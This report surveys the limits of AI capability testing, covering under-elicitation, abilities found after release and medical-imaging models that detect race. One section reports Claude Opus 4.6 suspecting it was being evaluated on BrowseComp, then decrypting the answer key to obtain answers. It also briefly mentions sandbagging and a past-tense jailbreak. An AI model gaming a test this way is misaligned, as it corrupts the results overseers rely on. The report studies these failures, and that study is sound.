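# AI capabilities that no evaluator thought to test for, or could recognise

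## What capability tests cover and what they miss

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Companies evaluate new models before releasing them, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own tests. Much of AI governance now relies on the results. Under "if-then commitments", for instance, a developer agrees in advance to take a step such as tightening security or pausing training if a model turns out to have a given ability. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on these tests, warned in a call for proposals with an April 2025 deadline that evaluations were not yet mature enough for that role.

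A test finds only what its designers thought to look for. In this report, a capability is something a system can do under some feasible prompt, with some feasible set of tools or after some further training, whether or not anyone has seen the system do it. A model can therefore have capabilities that appear in no test result and that its developer doesn't know about. This report covers how such capabilities escape notice, what past surprises reveal about them, and how well the available methods for finding them work. It also covers whether the problem gets worse when a system is more capable than the people testing it.

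### How a test works and where it can fail

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Users direct them by typing a request, called a prompt. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe the simplest kind of evaluation as giving the system a prompt and having a grader check whether the output matches expectations. Tests of agents, systems that act over many steps, are more elaborate. In the engineers' example, a coding agent receives tools, a programming task and a computing environment. It writes the software over many rounds of tool use, and automatic checks then test whether the software runs. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule.

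A capability test depends on people at three steps, and it can miss an ability at any of them. First, someone proposes the task. Next, someone gets the system's best attempt at it, which evaluators call elicitation. This includes wording the prompt, choosing the tools, setting the number of tries and sometimes fine-tuning the system, which means training it further on examples of the task. Finally, someone scores the output.

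Capability tests can miss an ability because nobody poses the task. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) gave language models a person's age, gender and occupation and a list of films the person had rated, then had the models predict the person's rating of another film. Researchers did not usually try large generative models on this problem. The largest model's typical error was 0.94 points on a five-point scale, slightly better than the 0.98 from predicting each film's average rating, but well short of the 0.82 that specialised systems reached.

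Evaluators can also under-elicit an ability, meaning that they test for it but their method does not bring it out. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of flaw in how programs handle memory. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and a working procedure. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

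The last possibility is that the system succeeds but is scored as failing. In one task from τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic-economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the customer could change cabin class first, and then change the flight because the higher class allowed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account that scores went down because the scoring guide expected an outright refusal. The company's engineers thought the model had found a better solution for the user. An airline might disagree, and Anthropic also reported that more explicit policy wording removed the behaviour. Either way, the test counted a skilful reading of the rules as an inability. People caught this error because they examined what the model did as well as its score.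 An ability stays unrecognised when evaluators cannot tell success from failure even after looking at the model's behaviour.

Sandbagging, in which a system underperforms on purpose, is a separate problem because the system hides an ability that the test might otherwise have found.

### Why a result is a lower bound

Success on a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. If a model finds a class of security flaw, evaluators know it can find that class of flaw, and no later result will change this. If it fails, they have learned only that this prompt, with these tools and this many tries, did not produce a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

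Let *T* be the best score a model reaches on a task across all the elicitation methods that evaluators tried, and let *F* be the best score across all feasible methods. The methods tried are a subset of the feasible ones, so *T* ≤ *F*, but evaluators can't determine the size of the gap from the test data. For GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tasks, *T* was 5% and *F* was 100%. If nobody has posed a task, *T* is undefined for it.

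Even the lower bound applies only to the task as posed, not to whatever ability the benchmark's name suggests. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It would probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but its performance in real attacks could be lower or much higher, because real attacks differ from those questions.

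Several findings suggest that tests often fall far short of *F*, though the typical gap is hard to establish. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, reports that performance can vary by up to 76% because of trivial differences in how evaluators lay out the examples in a prompt. Published research has a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, checked whether papers disclosed details such as the model's reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding and prompting strategy. *Frontier Lag* acknowledges that it could check only what researchers had reported, so a paper could pass every check and still badly understate a model's capabilities because its prompts were poor.

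Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that more thorough testing cannot, even in principle, establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. No known method shows whether testers have elicited a model's best performance, and new scaffolding or further training may turn a failure into a success at any time. Models can also learn skills from material in the prompt. CeSIA gives the example of Google's Gemini, which translated sentences from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, after researchers put a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. By this argument, a system that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills while doing the task.

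How much this matters depends on who would use the ability. If the concern is misuse by people, an ability that no person can elicit does no harm, so evaluators only need to be better at elicitation than attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think this is achievable in principle, for instance by giving evaluators versions of the model without safety training, but they doubt that current evaluations achieve it. Evaluators also lose this advantage if attackers obtain the model itself. If the concern is a system acting on its own against its developers' wishes, they think outdoing human attackers is not enough, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator had found. Fine-tuning, the strongest elicitation tool, needs examples of success to train on, and evaluators have none for a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered.

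Funders and testers have a practical reply. Open Philanthropy's call aimed only for reliable upper bounds "within available budgets". If evaluators knew how much each extra unit of effort on prompts, tools and training usually adds, and if those returns flattened out, a failure after heavy effort would be decent evidence that nobody with similar means would succeed. Most safety engineering doesn't require proof of absence, and the reply seems sound for misuse by people of ordinary means. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that later systems may need less scaffolding, which would make their capabilities easier to elicit. However, the call listed the shape of those returns as an open question. And however large the elicitation budget, evaluators spend it on tasks that somebody has already chosen.

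### Open-ended inputs

For much of the history of computing, evaluators knew which tasks to test because programs were built for specific ones, such as playing chess. Ganguli and colleagues describe four features that make large generative models different.

- **Smooth general scaling.** A model's average error in predicting text falls along a regular curve as its developers add computing power, data and size in the right proportions.
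- **Abrupt specific scaling.** Single skills can appear suddenly at some size, even while the average moves smoothly.
- **Open-ended inputs.** The models accept any text on any subject, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until some input happens to call on it.
- **Open-ended outputs.** Even when the request is fixed, the response is hard to predict, and it may be of a kind that resists scoring. The researchers published over three thousand imitation poems by a model and could offer only an informal opinion of their quality.

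The openness of inputs matters most for untried abilities. Ganguli and colleagues illustrate it with AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on OpenAI's GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, so a product built for one purpose had all the abilities of the underlying model. The researchers also suggest that a model's makers and users may be unaware of most of what it can do, and that larger models are harder to characterise than smaller ones. They do not base "most" on a count, and it is not obvious how anyone could count a model's abilities.

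"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes an experiment meant to show that a language model can have a capability nobody thought to test for. The researchers looked for a task that people would not normally give a language model and chose recidivism prediction, which means predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts in the United States have used a commercial program called COMPAS for this. The news organisation ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS risk scores and whether they reoffended. The researchers described each defendant's age, sex, charge and prior convictions using a short text that other scientists had written for a study of human judgement. Before each new case, they gave the model fifty cases with known outcomes, then compared the probabilities it assigned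 to "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

Accuracy rose with the size of the model. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It also had a similar bias. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model's false alarm rates were lower, at 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white ones, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues do not think anyone should use a language model for this purpose, and they chose the example because its dangers are obvious.

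The experiment is modest evidence of hidden ability. The researchers themselves point out that 63% accuracy is unreliable, and they warn that datasets of this kind contain measurement errors and biases. Part of the skill may also have come from the fifty examples. But the experiment does show that a model can have an ability nobody had reason to list, and this one was found only because someone looked for it. Court records also made the ability easier to recognise, because they showed who had reoffended. Without them, the researchers could have asked the model the same question and learned very little from its replies. It is hard to infer from one such discovery how many other abilities remain unfound, although Ganguli and colleagues think it likely that there are many. They add that the most surprising abilities tend to appear in the largest models, which makes these abilities harder to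 explore by experimenting on small, cheap models.

### The unexpected capabilities problem and the evaluation gap

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, concerns highly capable general-purpose models that might endanger public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. One problem it identifies for regulators, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during a model's development and after its release.

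A general-purpose model might excel at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible. Even a few tasks can take a long time to test. In one evaluation of AI research skills that CeSIA describes, the human comparison group alone spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks. When the American and British AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

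A model's abilities keep changing after testing ends. Customers fine-tune it on their own data, and developers connect it to search engines, calculators and other software. Users also discover better ways of prompting it, and one of the most effective was to tell it to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. A test before release measures the model with the tools and techniques available at the time, and later ones may let it do things it could not do when tested.

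If this is right, safeguards have to protect against abilities their designers do not know about, and rules for a few sensitive industries may miss the users who find those abilities first. The problem is worse when a developer has released a model for anyone to download, or someone has stolen it, because nobody can then withdraw it when a dangerous ability is discovered. The paper draws mostly on models from 2020 to 2023, and its claim that individual skills appear suddenly was already disputed when the paper came out. The point about the number of possible tasks does not depend on that claim.

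Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a broader term, the "evaluation gap", in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts. They use it to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They trace the gap to three weaknesses. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for example because multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts. Second, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, despite similar benchmark scores. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a system may go wrong. For example, people got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

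Capability tests can miss abilities, but they can also err in the opposite direction. Bengio and colleagues stress that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. A benchmark can make a model look better than it is on the tasks it includes while missing an ability outside them. Evaluators can't correct for the gap with a standard adjustment. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safely models behave, rather than how able they are, and the results moved by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. The direction of the shift differed between safety and ability, and its size could not be determined from results in one format.

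*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines one set containing every behaviour and ability relevant to the setting in which a system will work, and another containing those that evaluators have adequately characterised. Evaluators can list only the second set, so the share that testing covers is unknown. That share can shrink even if the model doesn't change, because a new deployment with new permissions or components makes more behaviours and abilities relevant.

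## Abilities found only after a model was built or released

Developers and users have often discovered abilities in a model after it was built or released. Sometimes nobody had given the model the task before, and sometimes people had but wrongly concluded that it couldn't do it. The best-known examples date from 2020 to 2026, and the discoveries came anywhere from hours to about two years after the model appeared.

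### Code and web pages from GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and was still gradually admitting testers that July, as England reported in *Open AI’s GPT-3 language model is blowing minds* (2020). OpenAI had not set out to teach the model to program. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, was surprised that it could write simple programs in the language Python. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he estimated that Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had scraped from the web, and the company had made almost no effort to select it. He accepted that the model could have memorised much of what it wrote, but said it could also handle new situations with code that existed nowhere on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work.

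OpenAI's own staff discovered in an early investigation that GPT-3 could write simple programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to a piece of code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a later OpenAI paper, reports the finding.

An outsider found that the model could also build web pages. In July 2020, about two months after the paper came out, Sharif Shameem, co-founder of the start-up Debuild, showed a tool that used GPT-3 to turn a description of a web page into working code. In one demonstration described by Business Insider, he asked for "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons". He explained in a tweet of 13 July, reproduced by AIhub, that he had to write only two samples to show the model what he wanted.

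Amodei may have had this tweet in mind at a conference in February 2023. According to the Washington Post article *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, he said that OpenAI had found unanticipated abilities such as Italian and Python while training GPT-3, but had learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript. He concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. He also worried that he could make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

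The million is a figure of speech, since Shameem was one of a limited group of testers. His discovery is still a clear case of an untried task. OpenAI knew that GPT-3 could write some code but apparently hadn't tried the closely related request for a web page. The Washington Post also points out that companies have a financial reason to release models early, because users find new uses for them.

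A formal coding test might not have revealed GPT-3's ability to code. OpenAI later built HumanEval, a set of programming problems, some of them comparable to simple job-interview questions, and GPT-3 solved 0% of them. The benchmark was too hard to detect a beginner's skill, so anyone with only that score would have recorded no coding ability, although testers had been using the model to build web pages a year earlier. That skill turned out to be a good sign of what further training could produce. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems.

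### Photographs, mazes and other visual tasks

OpenAI released o3, a model that can reason about images, in April 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of it working out where a photograph had been taken, often from small details of landscape or buildings. The news site TechCrunch observed that OpenAI's safety report for o3 did not address this use, despite the obvious privacy risk. Users had discovered how good the new model was at a task that was already known. OpenAI had discussed photo location as a privacy concern when it introduced an earlier image-reading model in 2023, and guessing locations from street images is a popular online game. OpenAI could therefore have thought to test o3 on this task, whether or not it did.

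Researchers at Google DeepMind searched more systematically for untried abilities in one of Google's own models, Veo 3, which generates short videos from a starting image and a written instruction. Google announced Veo 3 in May 2025 and released it in July. That September, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) reported testing it on problems from other areas of computer vision. They analysed 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they examined informally and seven that they measured in detail.

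The researchers posed each problem as a request for a video. To test whether Veo 3 could find the edges of objects, they gave it a photograph and asked for an animation in which the edges became black outlines and everything else faded away. To test whether it could solve a maze, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green circle. A program then checked whether the red circle had crossed a wall.

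Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes when it had ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3 could also pick out objects, edit images and complete some visual analogies, but it did worse than chance on analogies that involved reflecting or rotating a shape. Specialised programs still beat it on many tasks, such as edge detection, where it scored 0.77 and the best specialised system scored 0.90.

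Vision researchers had for years tested purpose-built programs on most of these tasks, but few people had thought to test a video generator on them. The film-rating and recidivism experiments that Ganguli and colleagues ran on language models were similar, in that the tasks were familiar and only testing a language model on them was new.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns, its first-attempt success rate was 40 percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst for recognisable shapes, and 64 points higher for random patterns. It separated objects more accurately against a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video production.

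Scoring could also understate Veo 3's abilities. Some of its edge drawings were more detailed than the human-made answer key, correctly tracing leaves and tyre treads, and the extra detail lowered its score. The model also tended to keep animating a scene after completing the task, so a score based on the last frame could miss a solution that appeared earlier. For these reasons, Wiedemer and colleagues call their results a lower bound.

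The Veo 3 results may not all come from the video generator. Google's public interface uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the generator, and the researchers think the language model probably solved some of the problems, such as the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry problems or a robot-navigation task from the image alone, so the video generator probably solved those. For the other tasks, the results are for the combined system. The researchers also judged success on the 62 informal tasks themselves, and took a single success in twelve videos as a sign that the model had the ability. That is a reasonable standard for showing that an ability exists, but it is little evidence that the ability is reliable.

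### Chess and the wrong kind of prompt

OpenAI released the language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. The same day, the programmer Slatton (2023) posted that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. The model beat a version of the chess program Stockfish rated around 1700 and lost respectably to one rated around 2000. Another user then had it play 180 games against Stockfish and GPT-4, and 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

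People had already been testing language models on chess for months, so this was not an untried task. Slatton himself had reported that GPT-4 could not play. He had described the board to it in words and asked it to reason in steps, and it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Someone had also added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations about six months earlier.

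The successful prompt imitated the standard text format for recording chess games, without explaining the task. It had a heading that named two grandmasters, followed by the moves so far, and the model continued the record. After seeing this work, Slatton came to believe an earlier claim that GPT-4 could also play at about 1800. He suspected that the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant had made the skill harder to reach. If he was right, his first result was a case of under-elicitation. GPT-4 had been available since March, so good evidence of the ability took about six months to become public, though discovering it in the new model took only hours.

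In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) investigated why the format mattered. He pointed out that the model was continuing a text, not trying to win. When a game began with a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move, the model replied with the same terrible move, as human players who recognise the joke tend to do. He then took positions from chess puzzles and constructed different sequences of legal moves leading to them. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when the preceding moves were implausible.

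Carlini offers two explanations. The model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and predicted weak play to match, or the strange moves may have disrupted its internal record of where the pieces were. If either is right, a test that presents a problem in an unnatural way may measure the effect of the presentation rather than the model's ability.

He also found a model output that an automatic test could easily have recorded as a failure to understand the rules. Chess notation writes castling on one side as "O-O" and on the other as "O-O-O". After an opponent castled with "O-O", the model continued with "-O", which turned the opponent's move into the other kind of castling. This was the closest the model came to an illegal move in his games, and it happened because his prompt was missing a space.

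The skill was probably less surprising inside OpenAI. The programmer Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper, which disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. The disclosure concerns GPT-4, not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it suggests that somebody at the company had thought about chess well before the public argument began. Willison also describes later experiments in which giving the model three worked examples greatly improved its play, as did having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one.

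### Step-by-step reasoning and other gains after training

Telling a model to reason in steps had produced one of the largest known improvements in arithmetic, though it did not fix GPT-4's poor chess. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems they gave a version of GPT-3. The same model's accuracy on the same problems from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

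This is a clear example of under-elicitation, because researchers had given GPT-3 arithmetic problems from the start. Matuschak (2023) cites the technique in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* as one that people discovered long after GPT-3 was built. Kojima's result came about two years after the GPT-3 paper. But the experiment used a later version with further training, so two years is the delay for the GPT-3 family, not for that particular model.

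The technique works because a model that writes out its steps can use each one as input for the next, while a model that must answer at once has to produce the final number in its next few words. This helps when a problem breaks down into steps that the model can put into words. No single way of prompting brings out every skill, however. In chess, for example, game records already give the model a format it has learned to continue, and discussing the board in words may take it away from that format.

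In the 2023 paper *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such improvements on a common scale. They reviewed techniques applied after the main training, including prompting methods, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on specially made data. For each, they estimated how much extra training would have produced the same benefit.

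A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which the computing power used in training would have to increase for a similar model to reach the same benchmark score without the technique. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

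On these figures, a model tested before such a technique existed would have scored about as well as a model trained with a fifth of the computing power or less would score with the technique. Each estimate applies only to the benchmark used to make it, not to the model's overall ability. A calculator, for example, helps a model a great deal with arithmetic but not with translation. The review also covers techniques that people thought worth publishing, which probably help more than the average technique an engineer tries.

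### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

Evaluators sometimes find an ability while testing for a different one. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well a system can search the web, using questions whose answers are hard to find online. In early 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it and found that the model had obtained some of the answers another way.

The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* summarises Anthropic's blog post about the episode. After searching without success, the model wrote in its reasoning that the question was unusually specific and might come from a test. It considered several benchmarks by name until it identified BrowseComp. It then found the relevant source code, worked out how the answers were encrypted, located a usable copy of the data and decrypted it, and checked the answer against ordinary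 web sources. Anthropic thought this might be the first recorded case of a model suspecting, without being told, that it was being evaluated and then seeking out the answers.

The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the episode as a threat to the reliability of benchmarks. The episode also involved an untried task, since nobody had asked the model to identify an exam from its questions and break into the answer key. Developers already test web search, programming and code reading separately, so the individual skills were probably not surprising. It was surprising that the model combined them without being asked, which reflects its tendencies as much as its abilities.

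The benchmark score showed almost no sign of anything unusual. Anthropic published corrected figures in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. When several copies of the model worked together, an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight of them, so the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. With a single agent, the improved check found three unintended solutions that the original had missed, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. These counts cover every kind of unintended solution, so decryption may explain only some of them.

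An automatic scorer gives a correct answer the same score whether the model found it by research or by decryption. Anthropic discovered the ability by examining how the model had reached its answers. The first check still missed some cases, and a model that left fewer traces would have been harder to catch.

### Google's Bengali claim

Some reported surprises have ordinary explanations. In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that one of Google's AI systems had taught itself Bengali without being trained to know it. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, told the programme that the system could translate Bengali after a small amount of prompting in the language.

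Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had previously worked at Google, pointed to the company's published description of PaLM, which appeared to be the model involved. The description listed Bengali among the training languages, at 0.026% of the text. That share is small, but PaLM was trained on about 780 billion tokens (words and word fragments), so the Bengali portion would have been roughly 200 million tokens.

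The system could apparently translate Bengali, but it was wrong to say that this ability had appeared without training. "Not trained for" can mean that the training data contained no examples of a task, or only that the developer did not aim to teach it. Python was also a small, unplanned part of GPT-3's training data, whereas OpenAI deliberately included strong chess games in GPT-4's. Wiedemer and colleagues say that Veo 3 was not explicitly trained for its tasks, which leaves open how much similar footage it had seen.

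Training data can make these discoveries less mysterious. It can also help developers decide what to test, since a developer who finds a large amount of chess or Bengali in the data has a reason to test the model on it. But the data can only suggest subjects. OpenAI could not have worked out how well GPT-3 could program from knowing that up to 1% of its text was Python, and no inventory of web pages would have listed the steps that Claude Opus 4.6 took to get the BrowseComp answers.

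### What a list of surprises leaves out

Like the recidivism experiment, these cases show that hidden abilities exist but not how many there are. They are also a poor guide to how long abilities go unnoticed.

A list of discovered abilities leaves out those nobody has found yet, so it makes the average delay before discovery look shorter than it is. In a hypothetical example, a model has 200 abilities that nobody knows about at release. Each month, users have a 50% chance of finding each of 100 easy ones and a 1% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. After a year, they would have found almost all the easy ones and about 11 of the hard ones. The average delay for these discoveries would be about two and a half months, but the average for all 200, once found, would be 51 months. The same distortion affects any list compiled while the search continues.

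People also report some discoveries more readily than others. A language model that plays chess or a chatbot that recognises a hillside makes a better story than a model that predicts film ratings slightly more accurately than a simple average. People are even less likely to publish failed attempts, so nobody knows how many tasks users tried before they found one that worked. Slatton did publish a failure, but the result later seemed to be wrong. Companies also have a reason to publicise unexpected abilities, since a product that appears to teach itself sounds impressive.

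Missing discoveries make the problem look smaller than it is, while publicity and careless claims about training make it look larger. Counting the stories doesn't show which effect is stronger. The Veo 3 study is better evidence because the researchers tried many tasks, reported success rates and described failures, including a video meant to show how to fold laundry. But they chose the 62 tasks themselves, and a different set might have given very different results.

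An ability that surprises the public may already be known to the developer. OpenAI appears to have known more about its models' chess than the public did, so the public's surprise may show only that the company had not told anyone. Amodei's account, however, suggests that OpenAI did not know GPT-3 could build websites, which would be a gap in the developer's own knowledge.

Users discovered within hours or days of release that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess and that o3 could work out where a photo was taken, because anyone curious could test these abilities with existing methods. Gains from step-by-step prompting took much longer to find because someone first had to discover the method. Public release may therefore reveal abilities on untried tasks faster than abilities that existing prompts fail to elicit, though a handful of famous cases cannot establish a general pattern.

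Almost all these abilities were also harmless in their usual form and easy to recognise. A chess program rejects illegal moves, the person who took a photograph knows where it was taken, and anyone can see whether a web page loads. Harmful abilities are probably under-represented, because someone who discovers that a model is good at an attack has reasons to keep quiet. Abilities that are hard to check are probably under-represented too, because users who could not follow a correct proof or a sound plan would not have known there was anything to report.

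## Abilities that human experts cannot recognise

An evaluator can watch a system succeed at a task without realising that it has succeeded, if the evaluator can't do the task and can't tell from the input and output whether the answer is right. In the best-studied example, image-recognition models can infer a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, but a radiologist looking at the same X-ray has almost no way to tell whether the model is correct.

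### Race in medical images

Models that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays wrongly judged Black and female patients healthy more often than white and male ones, even though the models received only the image. Nobody had explained why, but one possible reason was that the models could recognise race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, note that researchers had barely explored this idea, and describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that identifying race from a medical image is almost impossible.

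Researchers trained standard image-recognition networks to predict from chest X-rays whether a patient had reported being Asian, Black or white. They used three collections, from hospitals in Boston, at Stanford and at Emory University in Atlanta, which together held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. They tested each network on unseen images from the collection it was trained on, and then on the other two collections.

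The researchers report the results as the area under the curve (AUC). If a model scores how likely each patient is to be Black, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. To see whether something simple explained the results, they also trained models without the images, using facts about the patients that might differ by race.

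| What the model received | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed (Black patients) | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with random noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
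| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

The ability extended to other kinds of image, though it was weaker for some. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then damaged the X-rays to find out what the models relied on. A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and leaves fine texture. Models trained on such images could still identify race even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. A low-pass filter does the opposite, and performance held up until the loss of detail was obvious to the eye. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images as small as 160 by 160 pixels. Even a grid of 4 by 4 pixels, or sixteen squares of grey, gave better results than chance.

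The lower scores for noisy and blurred images may be partly due to how the researchers ran the test. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, explains that they added noise and blur only to the test images. The models had not been trained on noisy or blurred images, whereas the models in the filter experiments had been trained on filtered ones.

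Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature, in any part of the image or at any level of detail, that explained how AI could predict race from the images. They made heat maps of the regions that seemed to matter most, but when they covered those regions, the AUC was still at least 0.67. They also divided each image into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image did.

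Later research offers part of an explanation. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that Burns and colleagues identified race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, ignoring where those pixels were in the image. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) suggests that the way hospitals take their X-rays contributes. *RadDiff* (2026), which examined a model fine-tuned on 15,000 chest X-rays, attributes race prediction largely to such non-biological differences.

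*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found similar results for heart ultrasound. Models could judge age and sex accurately from the videos, including videos from other hospitals. They were less accurate on race, especially with videos from other hospitals, and seemed to judge it by detecting conditions already known to differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues had considered differences in equipment. Their models still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, and they presumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged all patients the same way. The cause is therefore still in dispute. If the cue lies in exposure settings, the models detect how hospitals photograph people, not anything about their bodies. Radiologists would still be unable to see the cue, but the ability might disappear if a hospital changed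 its procedures.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether radiologists could identify race, which Gichoya and colleagues had not done. They gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, and asked for each patient's sex, age group and race. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only marginally better than guessing on race. A model had an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients in the same images.

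The comparison slightly favours the model, because Yang and colleagues fitted its final step to examples with known answers, while the radiologists had no practice and no feedback. There were also only three radiologists. The study shows that experienced radiologists do not recognise race from X-rays, but perhaps some could learn to.

A model can also encode information about race when its developers trained it for another purpose. Banerjee and colleagues took a network they had trained to detect disease, froze all but the last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. If a system's capabilities include what it can do after some feasible further training, the disease detector was capable of predicting race before the new layer was trained.

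The detector could encode race without using it in its diagnoses. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* makes this distinction and cites work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Much of the information therefore seems to be in the X-rays, and general-purpose image networks may preserve it even without training on medical images.

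Banerjee and colleagues were most worried about how this affects human supervision. Hospitals often rely on an expert to check an AI system's work, but if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, a radiologist with access to the same images would not be able to tell.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Researchers at Google had found similar abilities several years earlier in networks trained on photographs of the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017), they used photographs from 284,335 patients to train networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, such as age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. They wanted to know whether the photographs contained information about a patient's risk.

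The networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. In the larger group, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. Results were much weaker for smoking, with an AUC of 0.71, and for blood pressure, where estimates were only moderately better than guessing the average. Poplin and colleagues describe these as factors that people had not thought were present or measurable in retinal images. They did not test how well eye doctors could do the same tasks.

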